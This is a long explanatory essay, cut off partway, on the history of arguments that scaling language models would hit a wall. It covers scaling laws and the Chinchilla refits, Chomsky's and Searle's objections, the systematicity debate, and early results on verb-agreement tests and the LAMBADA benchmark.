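# Arguments that scaling deep learning would hit a wall: meaning, data and reasoning, from 1957 to 2026

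## What scaling is, and what it would mean for it to hit a wall

Scaling means training larger neural networks on more data with more computation, while keeping the method broadly the same. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developed through scaling, and critics have long argued that it would stop working. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, gave a short history of those arguments. The first, which he credited to the linguist Noam Chomsky, was that a system of this kind can get syntax, the arrangement of words, but not semantics, their meaning. The next was that a model could make a sentence hang together but not a paragraph. The newest objections, when he spoke, were that good data would run out and that the models could not reason.

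Each time, Amodei said, researchers "either find a way around or scaling just is the way around". He expected the same again, but admitted he had "nothing but inductive inference" to go on. Ten years of progress made two more years seem likely, but no theory guaranteed that progress would continue.

Amodei had a company to finance, and the last objections on his list were still unresolved in 2024, so fewer had been overcome than "each time" suggests. His sentence also combines two outcomes with different implications for critics. If a bigger model of the same kind gets past an obstacle, the critic was wrong about scale, but if engineers had to invent something, the critic may have been right about scale and wrong only about the field's prospects. Telling these cases apart requires some detail about how the models learn and what improves when they grow.

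### Predicting the next token

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. The function's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has.

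Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes a passage of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The method can use so much of the internet because the correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

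The computation needed for training grows with both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Each parameter requires about six arithmetic operations per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 600 billion trillion operations.

This stage is pretraining. Post-training is everything afterwards, when developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence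 that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### Loss

Researchers measure success in pretraining by the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better.

In Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", let each word count as one token. With invented probabilities, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.05 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 2.00. A better model that doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.1 would lower the loss to 1.77.

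No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because it would have to assign a probability of 1 to every token that comes next. Many words could follow "I really like", so even a perfect predictor could only give each one the right probability. The loss it would still have is the entropy of the text.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on size. The team, which was mostly at OpenAI and included Amodei, trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in computation, as long as the other two were not bottlenecks. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always changes the output by the same percentage, so doubling the parameters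 cut the loss by about 5 percent whether the model was small or large.

The network's shape barely mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth fortyfold moved the loss by only a few percent. This strongly suggested that size mattered more than the details of design. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the curves at the top of the range they tested, but wrote that the trends "must eventually level off", because language has entropy, meaning that some of it is inherently unpredictable.

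Two years later a team at DeepMind fitted a formula with that levelling-off built in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and modelled the loss L as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of the text, the part of the loss that no model can remove. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's finite size, and this term shrinks as the network grows. B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

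The team tested its analysis by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a loss of about 1.94. That loss means the model gives the right token a probability of about one in seven, in the geometric mean. If the parameters could grow without limit on the same text, only the data penalty would remain, and the loss would stop at about 1.85. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cases, including Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much computation as Chinchilla.

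| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla's data, unlimited parameters | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.163 | 1.85 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

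Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and that shortage caused most of its avoidable loss. Chinchilla, a network a quarter of the size trained on more than four times as many tokens, had a lower loss. It also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, averaging 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0.

That result overturned the practical advice of 2020. With ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply both by about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, which normally shrinks towards the end of a run. The 2020 team had used one schedule for all its models, so midway through a run the adjustments were still large and the loss was higher than in a run planned to stop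 there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, gives a similar explanation and adds that the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only when the goal is the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

The important change for arguments about a wall was in the role of data. Under the 2020 advice, text played a minor part in scaling. After 2022, the amount of text had to grow in step with the size of the models.

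### How far to trust the formula

The constants in the published fit are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The 2022 team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents enough to bias its predictions. The new fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.97, and it would fall to about 1.89 with unlimited parameters and the same text. The new constants also imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 the team had used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

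The totals change little, but the share that more text could remove halves, from 0.16 to 0.08. This matters when using the formula to estimate how much a shortage of text would hurt.

Extrapolation is a bigger problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the runs in the 2022 data that used less computation, then used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much. The formula described the full data well but predicted the larger runs poorly, and the errors grew with the difference in computation. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 laws and has smaller errors in most of its comparisons, which suggests that the 2022 equation is a good approximation but not the final form.

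No one knows why loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that they had no solid theory and that, without one, it was hard to know when to trust the laws. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the question unresolved. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei guessed, in what he called pure speculation, that language contains a few very common patterns and a long, smooth tail of rarer ones, and that a network picks up a bit more of the tail with each increase in size. If he is right, the curve is smooth because the tail is smooth, and it could end wherever the tail does.

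The constants also depend on the training method and the text used. Better training techniques or better data can shift the whole curve, so a flattening curve for one method and dataset does not mean that the field is slowing down. For instance, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's published losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

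Most importantly, the formula predicts loss, but people care about abilities. The two are related, as Chinchilla's exam results show, but the same drop in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep improving performance on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. Post-training weakens the connection further. Kaplan (2026), the first author of the 2020 paper, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect for reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index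 of capabilities rose over time about half as fast as the scores of the best such models overall, so much of the progress would not have shown up in the loss.

### Three kinds of wall, two targets

"Scaling will hit a wall" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One kind of wall is a ceiling in principle: some ability cannot be learned by predicting text, however large the model and however much text it trains on. The claim that a model can learn form but never meaning is an example. A scaling law cannot settle this claim, because its term E measures the limit on how well anything can predict text, not whether a perfect predictor would understand the text. Testing for such a ceiling requires looking at what models do and at what happens inside them.

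A more ordinary obstacle is running out of a resource. Developers can buy more chips, but not text that nobody has written. In the formula, D stops growing while N continues to grow, and the loss approaches a floor such as the 1.85 in the table. This kind of wall can have a date, and from 2022 forecasters tried to estimate when human text would run out. The wall disappears if somebody finds a substitute for the resource.

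Scaling could also hit a wall because its returns become too small for their cost. Nothing runs out and every step still helps, but the steps become absurdly expensive. In the table, making both the model and its training text ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.25 to 0.12. The next halving takes another factor of a hundred. Whether that is worth the money depends on budgets and on the value of the last few hundredths. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even small steps near the floor might bring large gains in quality. Amodei told the Lex Fridman Podcast that leading developers were working at a scale of roughly a billion dollars in 2024 and would aim for clusters costing a hundred billion by 2027. If that was still not enough, he said, they would need either more scale or a more efficient method.

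He also raised the possibility that models might stop improving for reasons nobody understands. From the outside, that would look like a fundamental limit. But he recalled earlier plateaus that turned out to be numerical problems in training and went away once engineers fixed them, so a plateau alone does not show that the limit is fundamental.

The objections also have two possible targets. One is the pure scaling claim, which is that larger models and more data would reach human-level intelligence without any new method. The other is progress in deep learning as a whole, whether it comes from scale, invention or both. A critic can be right that scale alone is not enough but wrong to conclude that AI will stall. This would happen if human text ran short and developers got past the shortage with a new way of training.

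What counts as a new method therefore matters, though the boundary is not sharp. Chinchilla had essentially the same kind of network and the same training objective as Gopher, but was smaller and trained on more data, so its gains count as scaling. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes what the training rewards, so it counts as a new method. A defender of scaling can fairly reply that such methods also improve with more computation, and Amodei said in 2024 that Anthropic had measured similar scaling laws for them. That is a good reason to expect further progress from a method once someone has found it, but it does not show that the original recipe would have achieved the same results without the new method.

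## 1957 to 2011: the claim that statistics cannot yield grammar or meaning

Amodei credited Chomsky with the view that a statistical system can get syntax but not semantics. Chomsky actually doubted that statistics could deliver even syntax. The phrase about syntax and semantics comes from the philosopher John Searle, who was writing in 1980 about a different kind of program. Adger (2017), in *The Autonomy of Syntax*, says that linguists' idea of syntax as an independent system is often misunderstood, and points out that Chomsky's book ends by arguing that a theory of grammar can help explain meaning.

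### Two unseen sentences

That book was *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which began, as David Lightfoot notes in his introduction to the second edition, as notes for undergraduate classes. Chomsky wanted a grammar to be a device that produces all the grammatical sentences of a language and none of the ungrammatical ones. To show what could not serve as the basis for such a device, he used two strings of words:

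Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, so meaning cannot distinguish them. Yet an English speaker reads the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list of words, and finds the first easier to remember. Chomsky argued that frequency could not distinguish them either, because it was fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore have to reject both for the same reason. Similarly, a speaker may never have heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile", but knows at once that only "whale" makes a grammatical sentence. He concluded that models based on probability offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions about syntax.

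In 1969 Chomsky called the notion of the probability of a sentence "entirely useless". The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes the remark in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* and reconstructs Chomsky's reasoning. On any interpretation of the term that Chomsky knew, a new sentence would have a probability of zero, but people produce new sentences all the time.

### Sharing information between similar words

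The simplest statistical model, which estimates probabilities by counting, does behave as Chomsky described. If "green" occurs 5,000 times in a body of text and "tea" follows it 100 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 2 percent after "green". If "ideas" never follows "green", it gets a probability of zero. The model multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of a sentence, so a single unseen pair of words makes the result zero, and both strings get zero.

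But a statistical model does not have to count in the way that produces these zeros. It can use what statisticians call smoothing, which reserves some probability for events that have not yet been seen. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that a smoothing method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good had been published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book. Smoothing removes the zeros, but if it treats all unseen pairs alike, the model still has little basis for preferring one string to the other. To distinguish them, the model also has to use what it has learned about one word to make predictions about similar words.

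Pereira, then at AT&T, did this with 16 hidden word classes. To predict the word y after the word x, his model computes

P(y | x) = the sum, over all classes c, of P(c | x) × P(y | c)

P(c | x) is the chance that the word after x comes from class c, and P(y | c) is the chance that a word from that class is y. The training program learns both from unlabeled text. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly to fit the word pairs in the text, so words that tend to be followed by the same words end up with similar class probabilities.

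In an example with invented numbers, 80 percent of the words after "green" come from a class that consists mostly of nouns, because the text has many phrases like "green cars" and "green lawns". "Ideas" makes up one in a thousand of the words from that class, because of phrases like "new ideas". If the other classes are ignored, the model gives "ideas" a probability of 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 after "green", although the pair never appears in the text. In the reversed string, "green" follows "ideas". If only 2 percent of the words after "ideas" come from a class of adjectives, and "green" makes up one in 500 of the words from that class, the probability is 0.00004, one-twentieth as high.

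Small advantages like this multiply along the sentence. Pereira trained his model on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical string about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one, or between 11 and 12 times per word on average over the five words. The model was also much smaller than a full table of word pairs. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the full table has 100 million entries, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000. Neural language models later used the same principle, but replaced the classes with a long list of learned numbers for each word.

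Chomsky's sentence is famous enough to have appeared in newspapers, so Norvig repeated the test on a very large collection of books published from 1800 to 1954. His model was cruder than the one used on newspaper text, with smoothing but no word classes, yet it gave the grammatical string about 10,000 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. He also found that every two-word part of Chomsky's example had occurred, so Chomsky's factual assumption was wrong too, at least for pairs. The linguist Jon Sprouse and colleagues restate Chomsky's case but concede that it fails for these two strings. When they multiply the probabilities of three-word sequences, the two strings' probabilities differ about 38-fold.

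Neither calculation produces a grammar, because probability depends on sense and topic as well as grammar. Norvig notes that statistical models can also rate both strings as extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well". He counts that as a strength, since a grammar that only sorts sentences into good and bad cannot express the difference. For Chomsky's purpose it is a drawback, because a common mistake can be more probable than a correct but unusual sentence. Chomsky had already said in 1957 that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered throughout a list ranked by probability.

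### Sentences inside sentences

Chomsky's second, better argument in 1957 was that no machine with a fixed number of internal states can produce every English sentence. Such a machine produces a word each time it moves from one state to another. With probabilities attached to the moves, it is a Markov model, the standard statistical model of language at the time. English has paired words, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", and a speaker can put a whole sentence between them, including one with a pair of its own. The machine has to keep track of every open pair and close the pairs in reverse order. The nesting has no fixed limit, so any fixed number of states will be too few for some sentences. Capping the depth would avoid the problem in theory, but Chomsky answered that the resulting grammar would be little better than a list, and too complex to be useful.

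Chomsky had also considered word classes. In a footnote he gave the pattern "the man who … are here", where a verb phrase of any length can fill the gap. The beginning and the end can each look fine even though the whole is ungrammatical. Pereira's class model uses only the previous word to predict the next, so it cannot detect the error.

Norvig accepts this argument against chains of words but not against probability in general. Researchers can attach probabilities to rules that build sentences as trees, and such rules handle nesting. Chomsky had not ruled this out. He wrote in the same footnote that he would not call a more elaborate link between statistics and syntax unthinkable, but that every suggestion he knew of had obvious flaws.

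Scaling did face a wall for models that used tables of word sequences. By Norvig's count, such a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words needs a million billion probabilities to predict each word from the previous two. Each further word of context multiplies that number by 100,000, and no library has enough text to fill the table. Getting past this limit took a different kind of model.

These arguments drew on a claim by Chomsky and others that children hear too little language, and too few examples marked as wrong, to learn grammar by general-purpose methods, so some of it must be innate. In support, linguists often cited a theorem that E. M. Gold proved in 1967. It shows that if the candidate languages are all those that a certain common type of grammar can generate, a learner who hears only example sentences has no strategy guaranteed to find the right one. Norvig answers with J. J. Horning's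 1969 proof that the probabilistic versions of those grammars can be learned to within an arbitrarily small error. Pereira agrees that a learner needs some constraint on the grammars it considers, but denies that the constraint must be specific to language. That leaves open how much text a general-purpose learner would need.

### The Chinese Room

Searle's main example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, even though this isn't in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story, a position Searle called strong AI. His argument against it covers any computer program, including language models.

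John Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which symbols to hand back, based only on the symbols' shapes. Unknown to him, the writing contains a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers. Eventually his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either. He concluded that manipulating symbols by their shapes involves "only a syntax but no semantics", and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

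A common response, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols does the understanding. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and carry them out in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he would still understand nothing. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough to credit the system with understanding, there would be no principled way to deny it to a stomach, which can also be described as processing information.

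Searle's answer is weakest where he infers that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't. Someone who ran the program from memory might host a process that understands Chinese, even if he doesn't understand any himself. Searle considered this possibility and found it absurd. He argued that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But his claim about the Chinese part assumes what is in dispute, so he begs the question, as he accused his critics of doing.

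The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the legs, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. He responded in the same way to the idea of simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, by imagining a man who operates water pipes and valves with one connection for each synapse. If this argument works, using a neural network instead of written rules makes no difference to whether a computer understands.

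Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a thinking machine. But he held that running a program is not enough for thought, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. His argument's broader target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that plays that role.

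Searle's argument does not imply that language models will stop improving. He assumes from the outset that the room gives perfect answers, so test results can neither refute nor support his argument. If his argument identifies a limit, it is that even perfect answers would not amount to understanding, and a company could accept that and still sell models that give good answers.

### Symbol grounding

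In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's puzzle into a research problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad argued that some words must get their meaning from an ability to recognise the things they name, and that other words can then build on these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". Unlike Searle, Harnad proposed a solution, in which neural networks would learn to connect basic symbols to sensory input.

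Pereira agreed in 2000 that treating language as a self-contained system was a fundamental weakness of most computational work. But he added that text offers a weaker kind of grounding, in which sentences are evidence for other sentences. If "stocks", "bonds" and "bank" occur in the same passage, the bank is probably not a river bank. Programs could learn such associations from word counts alone, because people describe similar situations in similar ways. Search engines and programs that distinguish a word's senses already relied on these associations, though neither task requires much understanding.

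### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the school that models the mind as a neural network of simple connected units. Unlike Searle, they made a claim about what a system can do. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* starts from the observation that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily understand only one of them, because learning one phrase teaches nothing about the next, but real speakers have no such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it too, since anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. They were prepared to bet that it also holds for most animals. For example, an animal that can learn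 to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn the opposite choice.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mind working with structured symbols would build the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" from the same parts, so a mind that could have one could have the other. A network might instead have one unit for John as the lover and another for the girl as the loved. Having those units doesn't imply having a unit for John as the loved. An engineer could add one, or train the network on both sentences, but could equally well build a network that handles only the first. Connectionist theory therefore gives no reason why human minds never turn out that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, much as computer hardware does, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols rather than the network.

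Connectionists objected to how their work had been described. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to build structured representations in networks. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argued that the reasoning was too broad because, as written, it ruled out structure in every network, even one that implements a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Everyone agreed that such a network could handle structure, and the brain, which is somewhat like a network, plainly does.

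Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. If a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, the pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence. His examples included a network by Jeffrey Elman that processes a sentence one word at a time. Each word's effect depends on its position, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produce different patterns.

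Such networks can represent who did what to whom. But they need not be systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had challenged connectionists to explain why minds always are. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it generally unclear whether the proposed models met this challenge. The challenge may also have been too strict. A symbolic program need not be systematic either, since a programmer can write a grammar that allows "John" only as a subject. Something has to lead either kind of system to the general rule, and in a trained network it has to be the design or the training. Researchers later examined this with tests of compositional generalization, which measure how well a model handles new combinations of familiar parts.

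### Prediction and explanation

By 2011 statistical methods dominated work on language technology. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn towards learning from massive amounts of data. Chomsky answered that there had been some successes but a lot of failures, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. The successes he accepted combined statistics with some known property of language. For example, he had assumed in the 1950s that listeners could find word boundaries by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. This method turned out to find mostly syllables in English, but it finds words much better with the added constraint that each word has one main stress.

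He said other projects succeeded only in a sense new in the history of science, that of "approximating unanalyzed data". Someone could videotape swarming bees, run the statistics and predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. The scientists would not care, because they are not trying to do that. Similarly, videotapes of the view from his office window would give better predictions of what happens there next than the physics department could.

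This objection differed from the one Chomsky made in 1957, when he argued that a statistical model could not make the right distinctions. He now allowed that it could reach "a better and better approximation by more video tapes", which is close to what scaling laws later measured, but he denied that approximation was the aim. According to the introduction to an interview on chomsky.info (2012), his complaint was that finding regularities in masses of data was unlikely to yield the explanatory insight that science should offer.

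Norvig wrote his essay in reply, and Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* largely took his side. Norvig had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he changed methods, and he saw nobody switching in the other direction. He agreed that engineering success is not the sole measure of science, but considered it evidence that a model has something right. He also argued that language is partly a matter of probability, because listeners have to work out what a speaker most likely meant from noisy and ambiguous speech. He concluded that a good explanation of language must also involve probability.

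His survey of what scientists do is less convincing. He went through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and recent Nobel Prizes, and judged every item to be more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. He admitted that the distinction was hard to apply and that he might be biased. Even if most published work is description, scientists may be describing things in order to explain them.

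One of Norvig's examples supports Chomsky more than he acknowledges. If all n justices of the US Supreme Court shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices is equally accurate, and Norvig treats the two as the same theory. But he notes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice, because the table has no entry for ten. So explanation also helps with prediction in cases the data do not cover. The bee videotapes are limited in the same way as the table if the bees meet something new. Whether a network trained on enough text ends up with something more like the table or more like the formula depends on how networks work, not on what the aims of science are.

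## 2016 to 2020: larger models learn grammar, then coherent paragraphs

From 2016, researchers tested whether neural language models had learned something like general rules or had only memorized phrases. They used subject-verb agreement, which requires a verb to agree with its subject however far apart the two are.

### Agreement at a distance

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor because it can lead speakers to use the wrong verb form. Any number of words, including attractors, can separate a subject from its verb, so agreement is a practical test of the problem Chomsky raised in 1957 with "the man who … are here".

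Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million examples from Wikipedia, cut each sentence off just before a present-tense verb, and had networks predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used LSTMs, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. One with only 50 units, trained directly on this task, was wrong 0.83 percent of the time. Most sentences are easy, though, and a version given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2 percent of the time. The gap was much wider on hard sentences. With four attractors (nouns that differ in number from the subject) between the subject and the verb, the full network's error rate was still below 18 percent, while the error rates of versions given only nouns reached up to 84 percent.

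But that network had learned from examples labeled singular or plural. When the team trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, then checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, errors rose to 6.78 percent overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google model with 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many as the small model, did only slightly better. It chose the wrong form in 28.5 percent of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6 percent for the small model. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough for a model to learn agreement, and that developers who needed accurate agreement should add direct training on grammar.

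This was evidence that pure scaling would hit a wall, but it held for less than two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, again including Linzen, trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, in four languages, with up to 90 million words of Wikipedia for each. They also changed the test, because in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might get the verb right just because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Borrowing Chomsky's idea of grammatical nonsense, they made nine versions of every test sentence, replacing each content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passed if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

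The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last column covers an older kind of model that relies on counts of sequences of up to five words.

| Language | LSTM, original sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5 percent on the original sentences and 88.4 percent on the nonsense, about three points ahead of the network on both. The English scores are the least reliable, since they come from only 41 original sentences and their nonsense versions. Every score fell on the nonsense sentences, so meaning had evidently helped the networks. But *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that the scores fell less than they would have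 if the networks had relied only on which words plausibly go together.

Gulordava and colleagues then ran their English network on the 2016 test. It did far better than Google's model, and nearly as well as the network trained directly on agreement, though its layers had at most 650 units, compared with 8,192 in Google's. They credited careful tuning, but left open exactly what had made the difference. The training text may also have contributed, because their network had learned from Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences, while Google's had learned from news. Either way, better use of an existing kind of network was enough to get past this obstacle without making the network larger.

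*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that Lakretz and colleagues disabled parts of the network and found that very few units carried information about singular and plural over long distances. This is some evidence that the network had learned something closer to a general rule than a list of memorized phrases.

The LSTMs did not learn a fully general rule. Their accuracy still fell as the number of attractors grew, although the Italian speakers' accuracy did too. LSTMs also did poorly on some constructions that are rare in ordinary text. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) gives the example "The farmer that the parents love swims", where "the parents love" separates the subject "the farmer" from its verb "swims".

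### From sentences to passages

The next objection on Amodei's list was that a model could write a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. This was a fair description in 2015. One neural chatbot from that year gave replies that made sense individually but contradicted each other. When a user asked about its job, it said it was a lawyer, and when the user then asked what it did, it said it was a doctor.

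*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test of whether models could use a whole passage. The task is to guess the last word of each of 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, which average about 75 words. In the example used to motivate the test, the narrator sits under a tree eating toast and fruit and drinking cold, clean water, and the passage ends, "It almost made up for the lack of". The missing word is "coffee", which nobody could guess from the last sentence alone.

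The team made sure of this by testing each passage on people. Two readers in a row had to guess the word correctly from the whole passage. Then up to ten others saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each, and the team kept the passage only if all of them failed. About one candidate passage in 25 passed both tests.

The language models of 2016 got between 0 and 0.1 percent right, while choosing a random capitalized word from the passage would have scored 7.3 percent, because so many of the answers are characters' names. On ordinary passages from the same novels, the best model guessed the last word 22 percent of the time. The near-zero scores were partly a result of the test's design, since the team had first discarded every passage that was easy for any of four simple language models.

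Three years later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented GPT-2, which OpenAI built in four sizes and trained only to predict the next token of web pages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) presented its successor, GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best language models of 2016 | | 0.1 |
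| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 46.0 |
| GPT-2, second size | 345 million | 55.5 |
| GPT-2, third size | 762 million | 60.1 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | 63.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 76.2 |
| GPT-3, shown a few solved examples | 175 billion | 86.4 |

Some of this rise comes from how the researchers posed the task. GPT-2's wrong answers were mostly reasonable continuations that could not end a sentence, and filtering out very common words raised the largest model's score from 52.7 to 63.2 percent. The solved examples probably also helped GPT-3 by showing that the answer had to be a single final word. Copying from the training text had little effect on GPT-2's score, which fell only to 62.9 percent when passages that overlapped with that text were excluded.

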